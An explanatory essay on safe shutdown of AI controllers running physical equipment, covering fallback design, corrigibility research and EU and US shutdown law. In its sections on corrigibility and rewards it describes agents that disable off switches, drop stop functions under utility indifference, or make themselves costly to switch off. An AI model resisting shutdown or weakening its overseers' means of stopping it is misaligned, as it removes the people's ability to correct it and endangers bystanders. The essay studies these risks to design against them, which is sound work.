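Safe mode's most useful feature for other remote machines is that it needs no outside command. The fallback is already on board, and losing contact can trigger it, as when a drone flies home after its radio link fails. An operator who wanted to withdraw an AI from an undersea vehicle could build in a similar fallback, using a timer that hands control to a simpler program unless a person renews the AI's authority. Designers would also have to list the moments when that handover would be dangerous, as LADEE's team did, and prepare a different response for each.

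A spacecraft's ability to wait is much harder to copy in other systems. A spacecraft between planets keeps to its path with its engine off, and the space around it is mostly empty, so it can wait for days without endangering bystanders. A ship that stopped its engine would drift with the wind and current. Even at 1 knot, it would move about 17 km in the nine hours New Horizons needed for one exchange with Earth, possibly onto rocks or into a shipping lane. Its fallback mode would have to keep steering the ship or anchor it somewhere safe.

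On Earth, people can also block the signal on purpose. If a machine always stops when it loses contact, anyone with a radio jammer can stop it, and can choose the place where stopping does the most harm.

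## Whether a general-purpose AI controller can have a safe state fixed in advance

Engineers can design a spacecraft's safe mode before launch because they know the spacecraft and its mission. A general-purpose AI controller, such as a language-model agent with access to physical equipment, has no fixed job. It may run several kinds of machines at once, take on new tasks from hour to hour, and lose its control authority partway through any task.

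### One agent and three devices

Suppose an agent manages the heating, a battery and a delivery robot in an office building on a winter evening, when it is −5 °C outside. At 6 p.m. the heating is off because electricity is expensive, and the indoor temperature has fallen to 19 °C. The battery is supplying 40 of the 60 kW that the rest of the building uses. It holds 60 kWh, including a 20 kWh reserve for emergency lighting. The robot is carrying a parcel and is halfway through a fire door, on its way to a lift that the agent has reserved for it. At that moment the building manager stops trusting the agent and disconnects it.

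| Device | If it holds its last command | If it switches off | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Stays off, and the building cools to 15 °C in about nine hours | The same | A thermostat, within hours |
| Battery | Starts to use up the reserve after an hour | The grid has to supply another 40 kW at once | A limit that protects the reserve, within an hour |
| Robot | Keeps driving with nothing choosing its route | Blocks the fire door | To clear the doorway and park, within a minute or so |

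The nine-hour figure is based on the assumption that the building loses heat with a time constant of 50 hours, so the indoor temperature after *t* hours is −5 + 24e^(−t/50).

No single instruction suits all three devices. "Switch off" leaves the fire door blocked, "hold" drains the battery, and "go back to how things were this morning" recharges the battery at the most expensive time of day. Planning for every combination of circumstances is also impractical. If each device can be in any of four conditions that need different responses, three devices have 64 combinations and ten have over a million.

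Unfinished work adds to the trouble. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside an AI company and listed ways in which stopping it could go wrong. Their agent works on software, but several of the failures have close equivalents in the building:

- A stop can interrupt an operation between its destructive and constructive steps. The building agent may have deleted the old heating timetable and not yet written the new one.
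- A stopped program can leave a shared resource locked. The lift may go on waiting for a robot that isn't coming.
- Programs that the agent started can outlive it. A script may keep sending commands to the battery.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who study side effects in reinforcement learning have had to define exactly what it means for an agent to do nothing. They want an agent to finish its task without breaking things that nobody thought to mention, so they subtract a penalty from its reward:

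reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. The baseline for measuring side effects is therefore a prediction of what would happen if the agent were abruptly shut down. They point out that this fails for an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the baseline contains a crashed car, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

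Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing would often be safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous in a task that needs continuous control. Doing nothing from the start of the task isn't necessarily safe either, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. *Low impact agency* (2023) extends the point to any task where sudden interruption is harmful.

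These are thought experiments, but their logic doesn't depend on measurements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but concede that it is hard to define such a baseline independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a safe policy for each task, which takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, in which the agent always delegates to a human. That would suit the heating, because the manager has hours to act, but not a case like Air France 447, where the pilots had less than a minute.

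All these repairs replace "nothing" with a fallback controller for a particular job. None of them provides a universal baseline, so someone must still decide who writes each fallback.

### What corrigibility asks of a shutdown

The best-known theoretical treatment of AI shutdown is by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it at least:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
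- does not manipulate or deceive them
- repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them
- preserves their ability to shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems

These requirements would help in the building, because a corrigible agent that noticed a dead thermostat would tell the manager. But they mainly concern whether people can stop the agent, and they don't specify what the equipment should do when that happens. The paper's mathematics assumes that the programmers already have a function that rewards shutting down properly, and a footnote calls this assumption unrealistic.

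Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has begun to construct a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery as soon as the shutdown signal arrives may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down whatever it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They don't choose between the two, and they warn that ordering the agent to dispose of dangerous materials before shutting down could cause unintended harmful behaviour.

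Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, separates two goals. The first is to build an agent that switches itself off and does nothing else. Even this is hard to specify, because a very capable agent might take drastic steps to keep anything from ever reactivating it. The second is to build an agent that safely aborts all its earlier plans and actions, which the entry considers harder and suggests leaving until later. Physical equipment needs something close to the second from the start, because a robot may already be in a doorway when it is told to stop.

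### Safe states that belong to the equipment

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by defining a safe state for each piece of equipment instead of for the AI. The heating needs a thermostat set to 20 °C, and the battery needs its own controller to stop it discharging below the reserve. The robot needs a simple program that moves it out of the doorway at low speed, stops for people and parks in the nearest marked bay. None of these fallbacks depends on what the agent was trying to achieve, so engineers need one per device rather than one for each plan the agent might make.

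Under this arrangement, the agent may control a device only if engineers have verified the device's fallback, and only while the device is in a state from which the fallback can recover it. The fallback must also use its own copy of the timetable, which the agent can't delete.

AI control of data-centre cooling has worked like this since at least 2018. DeepMind (2018) describes a system in which the AI sent instructions from the cloud and the local control system checked each one against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time and return to conventional on-site rules. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, smoothly enough to prevent sudden changes.

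Handovers can even be routine. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials at two sites that cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control alternated daily between the AI and the existing controller so that both operated in similar weather. The researchers discarded the data from the two hours after each handover, presumably because the previous controller's decisions were still affecting the building. A fallback for the office heating would likewise take over a building still affected by the agent's decisions from the last few hours.

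A learned controller can also hand over control by itself. The controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) switches to a rule-based one when it is highly uncertain about the outcome of every plan it has generated. It would not switch if the model's prediction were wrong but its estimated uncertainty were low.

All three examples involve heating or cooling, where the process is slow and a conventional controller already existed. They are good evidence that the office thermostat would work as a fallback, but weak evidence about the robot.

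For robots, the closest proposal limits in advance what the model may do. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a language model suggests actions for a delivery robot but cannot give itself any authority. A person signs a digital mission that fixes the permitted actions, objects, areas and times. The robot acts only if the action passes two checks outside the model, one for whether it falls within the mission and one for whether it is physically safe. Once the mission expires, new suggestions from the model have no effect.

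When its mission expired, the robot would still be in the doorway. A signed mission could therefore include a short list of emergency actions, such as clearing a doorway, setting down a load and returning to a parking bay, which the robot's fallback controller could carry out without the model. The list has to be short enough for engineers to test every action, and each action needs its own conditions, because setting down a parcel is harmless on a corridor floor but not on a staircase.

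CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control is consistent with this. Its last principle, as SecurityWeek summarises it, is to maintain oversight and embed safety and failsafe systems. The operator still has to draw up the detailed list of devices and their fallbacks.

### Falling back to a weaker model

The agent may also answer tenants' questions, rearrange deliveries and book repairs, which a thermostat or other conventional controller cannot do. One proposal is to switch to an older or weaker model that people trust more. The AI provider would redirect requests to that model as soon as it had reason to distrust the main one, using instructions it had adapted and tested beforehand. This could keep useful services running during an investigation.

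Someone needs the authority to order the switch to a fallback. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents from several developers to reconstruct how a typical AI company controls its internal models. They found that the company could fall back to a weaker trusted model or to a process led by people, but they found nothing in the documents about who had the authority to order this. An executive could approve temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but nobody had a matching role for cutting a deployment back. Companies may have such roles without disclosing them publicly.

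A weaker model may also share the fault. If both models rely on a building map that shows the fire door as an ordinary door, the replacement will park the robot in the same place. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), raises this problem for a different design, in which the AI's main goal is to get itself shut down. If a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, lets the AI achieve that goal, earlier models may be able to achieve it too. An outage or a misleading document that reaches every model the building uses may likewise affect the replacement.

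A weaker model can therefore reasonably take over the agent's office work, but it is a poor substitute for the thermostat or the battery's limit, which should keep working without any model.

### Keeping shutdown possible

The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues treats the loss of a safe way to stop as a hazard in its own right, before anyone has tried to stop anything. It sets three constraints:

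1. The system must not create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point during operation.
2. If such a dependency appears, the system must detect it and restore the ability to shut down before the AI may continue with actions that affect safety.
3. If losses have already occurred because nobody could shut the AI down, the operator must stop or isolate it by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and then redesign the system.

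The second constraint is the most useful for the building. If the battery's own controller failed its weekly test, the agent would lose authority over the battery until somebody repaired the controller, even if the agent was working perfectly.

The third needs care when the AI runs physical equipment. Cutting the network stops commands abruptly, which is safe only if each device already has a fallback that starts when commands stop. Revoking credentials may take effect late because, as Carlucci and colleagues note, a program can keep its old powers through a credential it stored before the change. The battery should therefore close any open session when the manager withdraws the agent's authority, not just refuse new ones.

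These constraints come from a workshop paper that describes its results as exploratory. They specify what must remain possible but don't provide the fallbacks needed to keep it possible.

### Devices that are safe separately but not together

Each fallback in the office can work as designed and the building can still lose its power. After the cutoff, the thermostat finds the building a degree too cold and runs the heating at its full 50 kW. The battery stops discharging to keep its reserve. The robot parks and charges at 2 kW. With the 60 kW that the rest of the building uses, the total is

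60 + 50 + 2 = 112 kW

If the grid connection is rated for 80 kW, the building is drawing 40% more than its limit, and the main breaker will eventually trip. The lift then stops, and so does the heating that the fallback was meant to restore.

Carlucci and colleagues draw on a school of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, which engineers can't work out from the reliability of its parts. A fairly simple remedy in the office is to limit the heating to 15 kW until the staff go home. The total is then 77 kW, and the building cools too slowly for anyone to suffer. A small site controller, independent of the AI, can enforce the limit. A device that loses contact with that controller should default to the lowest allowance.

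One agent may run thousands of such buildings. Restoring them all at once would strain the grid as much as the mass disconnection of data centres, so the fallbacks also need staggered start times.

Shared limits are much easier to list than combinations of device states. In the office, they are the grid connection, the lift and the escape routes. But a general-purpose agent can create unlisted dependencies between devices. It might discover that warm air reaches a cold room if the robot holds a door open, and the heating would then depend on where the robot stood. The designer can prevent some of these dependencies by restricting each device to approved uses. Others will be found only when somebody cuts off the agent and watches the whole building.

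### Dependence on the agent

The 80 kW limit may be a result of relying on the agent. Suppose the building originally had a 120 kW connection, which could carry the 112 kW. The agent then kept peak demand so low for several years that the owner moved to a smaller, cheaper connection. The decision was sensible as long as the agent kept running, but it removed the margin that had made it safe for the simple fallbacks to operate at the same time.

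Conitzer describes the same danger on a larger scale. A powerful AI works well for a long time, people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then it shuts down. Going back to an earlier model might work if the shutdown doesn't cause damage too quickly. The scenario is speculative, but the same dependence can develop without a powerful AI, as thermostats break unnoticed, timetables go out of date, and the one employee who could run the heating by hand retires.

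Using the fallback regularly is the best protection. If the trial sites had run on their old controllers for one day in 30, they would have given up only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of their 9% to 13% savings. The test day should sometimes be the coldest of the month, since running the fallback only in mild weather reveals little about how it would handle the cold. The owner should also size the grid connection, battery reserve and staff for what the building needs without the agent.

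### Rewards that make stopping costly

An owner may come to depend on a controller by accident, but the way people reward the controller can also encourage dependence. Suppose the manager can choose between two versions of the agent. Version A keeps the building easy to run without it and saves €100 a month. Because switching it off is easy, the manager does so at the first serious doubt, which has a 2% chance of arising each month. Version A therefore runs for 50 months and saves €5,000 on average. Version B saves only €60 a month but leaves the building hard to run without it, so the manager tolerates more doubts and has a 1% chance of switching it off each month. It runs for 100 months and saves €6,000 on average.

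Version B scores higher on total savings, although it does worse in every month. A learning controller could pick up this behaviour only if its training included the possibility of being switched off. Owners can produce the same result without training by keeping whichever version they rarely have to stop. Neither case requires the controller to want to survive.

Experiments with very simple agents show that the details of the reward can determine whether an agent prevents its own shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world where it could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. The agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losing future options, but not when it was also penalized for gaining them. Penalizing gained options also discourages useful changes. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps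 collecting rewards after finishing its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues examined a more direct remedy, called utility indifference, which pays the agent compensation when somebody presses the shutdown button. Let *N* be the value of an action if nobody presses the button, and *S* its value, judged by how well the shutdown goes, if somebody does. The compensation is *N* − *S*, so the agent expects

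S + (N − S) = N

after a press, the same as without one. In this model, it won't pay any cost merely to change the chance of a press. But *S* has dropped out of the calculation. Suppose that the office agent is writing new control software for the battery. With a proper stop function, the software has *N* = 100 and *S* = 50. Without one, *N* = 101 and *S* = −1,000. The agent chooses the version without a stop function, because 101 is more than 100. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the harm.

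*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Together with other conditions, this leads an agent to ignore how likely it is to be shut down sooner rather than later. If the training works, the agent won't resist the manager's decision to shut it down, but the manager would still need a fallback for the battery.

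Something other than the agent therefore has to ensure that the system can be stopped safely. A penalty in the agent's reward isn't enough, because if the penalty for draining the battery's reserve is €10 and electricity prices make draining it worth €12, the agent will drain it. A limit in the battery's own controller holds however much the agent would gain by breaking it. But the limit costs the owner some savings, and it protects only what the designer thought of, so an agent could respect every limit and still leave the lift locked. Cutting the agent off without warning, with staff ready to step in, would reveal some of these gaps.

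Soares and colleagues would object that it is unwise to build a system that has a motive to resist its creators, even if it lacks the means. A far more capable agent might find a way around limits its engineers thought were solid. That is a good reason to work on the agent's motives as well, but not to leave out the limits, which engineers can already install in a battery.

With such limits, engineers can fix safe states in advance for the devices they know and the resources those devices share, but not for new tasks the agent may be given later. For example, if the owner wants the delivery robot to start helping visitors down the stairs, the agent should have to wait until someone has worked out and tested what the robot does if it loses contact with the agent halfway down.

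## What shutdown laws require and what they would need to say

An owner who installs an AI controller has little reason to pay for a tested fallback unless a law requires one. The few legal texts on stopping AI systems mostly require that people be able to stop the AI. They contain much less about what should happen to the equipment afterward.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable the people who oversee it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

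In this sentence, "the system" is the AI system, not the equipment it controls. The provider of a program that operates a valve could argue that the program has halted safely once it stops sending commands, whatever position the valve is in. Under a broader reading, a "similar procedure" includes handing the valve to a fallback controller, and the safe state includes the condition of the equipment. This reading fits the article's aim of reducing risks to health and safety, but the wording does not establish which reading is correct.

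Article 14 also does not specify how quickly the system must reach the safe state, how long that state must last, or who must take over. It requires that people be able to "override or reverse" the AI's output, but reversing a command to a cooling valve does not remove the heat that has already built up.

All these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could reasonably leave out an immediate stop on a ventilator. The article does not specify what the provider must supply instead.

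### Where and when Article 14 applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery.

| Equipment | Does Article 14 apply to its AI? | From |
|---|---|---|
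| Road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Yes, if the AI is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices | Yes, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machines and industrial robots | Not directly; the Commission must add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
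| Cars, trains and aircraft | Not directly; the Act works through the rules for each sector | No single date |

AI systems of a type already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could install a controller in early 2027 and run it for decades without having to meet Article 14.

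For products, the term "safety component" covers components meant to prevent harm and also those whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a malfunction could injure a passenger.

The definition of a safety component is narrower for critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines it as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people but is "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this excludes an AI that runs the main process, since the process needs a controller.

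The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples that refers to draft guidelines, applies this test inconsistently. It counts an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although that looks like a main controller. It excludes an AI that forecasts power grid imbalances, even though a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. It excludes another forecasting system because other equipment handles the core safety functions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, adds that an AI is high-risk only if the organisation using it is officially designated as a critical entity, so the same AI could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

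A utility that keeps its safety system separate from its AI, as engineers recommend, may be less likely to fall under Article 14. This is reasonable for a forecasting tool but less so for an AI that moves valves, because someone or something still has to take over when the AI stops.

### Emergency stops in the EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, is more specific about the physical machine. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or permit "safeguard movements", which could include a humanoid lowering itself to its knees. Like ISO 13850, the Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

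There are several exemptions:

- A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures that the risk calls for.
- Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand need none either.
- Separate rules govern the travel of mobile machines. If power steering loses its supply, for example, the driver must still be able to steer until the machine has stopped.
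- The Regulation does not cover cars, aircraft, trains or seagoing ships. It also leaves out nuclear equipment if compliance might undermine the safety of the installation.

The first exemption correctly allows for cases where stopping does not help. But it specifies no alternative, so the designer has to find one under the general duty to reduce risk.

Other provisions come closer to what an AI-controlled machine needs. Loss of power or a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it or bring it to a safe position and state. A control system that changes its own behaviour must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". Compliance would be hard to show for a household robot that takes any instruction.

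For machines that work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. This provision does not cover cases where stopping everything at once causes the harm.

The new AI rules for machinery must reflect Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, says that the rules' effect will depend on their precise content. The Commission could use them to clarify that the safe state is a condition of the machine.

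### Montana's bill and California's veto

Montana's legislature considered a more useful duty in 2025 and then dropped it. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that an AI controls in whole or in part. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the AI, would have had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control over the infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time
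- consider, as appropriate, the disruption that a full shutdown might cause
- adopt a risk management policy, review it every year and test it, with a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI

The first of these duties concerns control authority, so a power station could comply while continuing to generate. The third would have required a tested fallback, which Article 14 does not mention. The words "reasonable" and "human" were the weak points, because a reasonable time might be hours at a reservoir but less than a second on a power grid, where no person could take over fast enough.

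The enacted version, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The deployer writes this policy after deploying the system, when adding a missing fallback is more expensive. A plan prepared under federal requirements also complies.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) further limits the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) confirms that an amendment removed the Act's shutdown requirement. A deployer can now comply without finding out whether its staff can run the plant by hand.

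The phrase "full shutdown" had already appeared in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly stop training and running any such model under their control, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. But a developer often doesn't know what equipment its customers have connected to a model, and the bill did not require customers to have a fallback. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

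### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most practical government text is voluntary guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. They advise operators of industrial equipment to make sure that every process involving AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety limit, and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures.

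The agencies advise operators to keep a list of the components that rely on the AI, ask whether a product can work without a constant link to its vendor's cloud, and agree on the conditions under which they can disable its AI features. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

The guidance lets each operator set the thresholds and sets no time for the handover. It warns that when an AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a good reason not to rely on manual control alone.

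### Eight draft duties

A binding law could place most duties on the operator of the equipment, who knows what it does, and require the AI's supplier to provide the information and controls the operator needs. The main duties might be as follows.

1. **For each phase of operation, the operator must name the physical condition that counts as safe and say how long it lasts.** A crew can switch off an aircraft at the gate but not in the air, so one safe state cannot cover both. The main objection is that a general-purpose AI may bring about phases that nobody has listed. The duty would keep the AI out of those phases until somebody had assessed them, which would slow down new uses.

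2. **The operator must be able to withdraw the AI's control authority without removing power from the equipment.** On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim. A second control could confuse someone in an emergency, so it should look different from any emergency stop, and the emergency stop should keep priority.

3. **The operator must state how long the equipment can safely go without control, and show that the fallback takes over sooner.** This would replace Montana's "reasonable" time with a figure that an inspector can check. Operators could fairly object that the time varies with load, weather and wear. They should therefore calculate it for the worst conditions in which they allow the AI to operate.

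4. **The fallback must work without the AI, and the AI must not be able to alter it.** This includes the fallback's sensors, settings and power supply. A person should count as a fallback only if tests show that the staff on duty can take over in time. Separate equipment costs more, and integrated systems sometimes have fewer faults, so the law should allow sharing where the operator can show that one failure won't disable both controllers.

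5. **The AI may control the equipment only while the fallback could still bring it to a safe state.** Otherwise the fallback may be useless when somebody needs it. This is probably the most expensive duty, because an AI may perform best in states that the fallback can't handle. For a walking robot, nobody can calculate the boundary exactly either, and a regulator might have to accept a tested probability of success.

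6. **The operator must regularly withdraw the AI during real operation, including under heavy load, and record the result.** A test in calm conditions reveals little about a difficult handover. But tests can cause accidents themselves. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of backup power for its cooling pumps. Operators should be able to start with a simulator and postpone a live test if the process is unstable.

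7. **Anyone who runs many units must plan how to withdraw the AI from all of them, and agree on the plan with whoever manages the road, grid or other shared system.** The robotaxis in Wuhan and the data centres in Virginia showed why. Withdrawing the AI in stages leaves some units under its control for longer, so the plan also needs a faster version for an AI that is actively causing harm.

8. **If no fallback meets these duties in some phase, the AI may not control the equipment in that phase.** Without this rule, an operator could record that no fallback exists and carry on. A strict ban might deny a patient the only available treatment, so a regulator should be able to grant exceptions where going without the AI is more dangerous.

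### Testing the duties on a reactor's cooling

In the earlier hypothetical, a chemical reactor at 400 K reaches its point of no return, 408 K, about 20 minutes after losing cooling. An AI controls the coolant valve, and the shift supervisor stops trusting the AI in the middle of a reaction.

Existing law would give the supervisor little help. Chemical plants are not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. Article 14 might apply if the AI were part of the reactor's pressure equipment and its failure endangered people, but a supplier could argue that a button to end the program was enough. Montana's original bill would have required a return to human control, in this case within 20 minutes.

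The outcome depends on what the supervisor's command does.

| Effect of the command | What happens to the reactor |
|---|---|
| Ends the program, and the valve holds its last position | If the AI had just closed the valve to warm the mixture, the reactor passes 408 K after about 20 minutes |
| Cuts all power | The coolant pump and stirrer stop, and the mixture heats up in the same way |
| Withdraws the AI's control authority | An ordinary temperature controller takes over the valve and holds 400 K |

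Only the last command meets the second and fourth duties. Under the first duty, the plant would define the safe state during the reaction as a closed feed valve, a running stirrer and enough cooling to keep the mixture at or below 400 K. Before the reaction starts, while the ingredients in the vessel are still cold, cutting all power might be safe.

The third and fifth duties matter most if the AI finds that it can raise output by running the reactor at 406 K. The ordinary cooling can still balance the heat, so nothing looks wrong. If the cooling then stops, the time needed for the temperature to rise by *ΔT* is roughly

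t = (c_p θ / q₀) (1 − e^(−ΔT/θ)), where θ = R T₀² / E

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for the time to runaway. At 406 K, the mixture produces 15.6 W/kg and *θ* is 13.7 K, so a rise of 2 degrees takes

t = (2,000 × 13.7 / 15.6) (1 − e^(−2/13.7)) ≈ 240 s

Running 6 degrees hotter therefore cuts the time available from 20 minutes to 4, which is too short if the emergency cooling needs 8 minutes to take effect. The fifth duty would limit the AI to about 404 K, and the plant would lose some output.

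To meet the fourth duty, the emergency cooling needs its own sensor and valve, and the AI must have no access to the trip limit. A plant that follows IEC 61511 should already have most of this, along with the figures that the third duty requires.

For the sixth duty, staff could first practise the handover with the vessel full of water. This would test the valves and controller, but water gives off no reaction heat. The next test would have to use a real batch at 400 K, where staff would have some time to correct a failed handover.

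Suppose the plant has five such reactors, and their shared pump can supply emergency cooling to only two at once. If withdrawing the AI opened all five emergency valves, each reactor would get 40% of the water it needed. Under the seventh duty, the plant would instead switch all five reactors to their ordinary controllers and save the emergency cooling for any reactor that got too hot.

The eighth duty would forbid the AI to run the reactor at 412 K if ordinary coolant at 390 K were the only fallback. At 412 K, the mixture makes 24 W/kg of heat and the coolant removes 22 W/kg. The AI might hold the temperature steady by constantly adjusting the coolant, but the mixture would run away under a fallback that couldn't do the same. If the plant installed emergency coolant at 370 K, that coolant could recover the reactor from up to about 423 K. The reactor could then run at 412 K if the colder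 coolant arrived within about 10 minutes.

For a nuclear reactor, a duty that ended when the control rods dropped would miss the decay heat that melted three cores at Fukushima.

The test also shows that none of the listed duties specifies when the supervisor should withdraw the AI. The thresholds in the CISA guidance would fill this gap. For example, the plant could withdraw the AI automatically at 403 K, before emergency cooling starts at 404 K.

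### Detailed rules or sector regulators

Opponents of such a law could argue that detailed rules preserve today's designs, and that regulators who know each industry should decide what to require. There is good evidence for this. Spain's fixed-power-factor rule kept solar and wind plants from helping to control voltage before the 2025 blackout, and the emergency stop rules for machinery don't suit a robot that needs power to stand.

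The EU has already moved toward a "sectoral approach" to machinery, which it justified by the specific nature of the sector. Its postponement of the high-risk rules illustrates a weakness of general laws, which may have to wait for technical standards that don't exist yet.

But regulating each sector separately leaves gaps. Walking robots fell between three existing standards, and NERC did not regulate the data centres that dropped off the Virginia grid in 2024. An AI that runs a building's heating, battery and delivery robot could come under several regulators, none of them responsible for the limit on the building's grid connection.

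Legislators could put the eight duties into law and leave the times, test intervals and acceptable probabilities to each sector's regulator. The duties require a result rather than a particular device, so the chemical plant could install colder coolant and run its reactor hotter. They would add paperwork for operators whose sector rules already require the same things, so a regulator should be able to accept the evidence those operators already have.

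Article 14 could require a procedure that brings *the equipment under the AI's control* to a safe state. A supplier could then no longer comply just by ending the program. This change would suit every sector and need no new technical standard.
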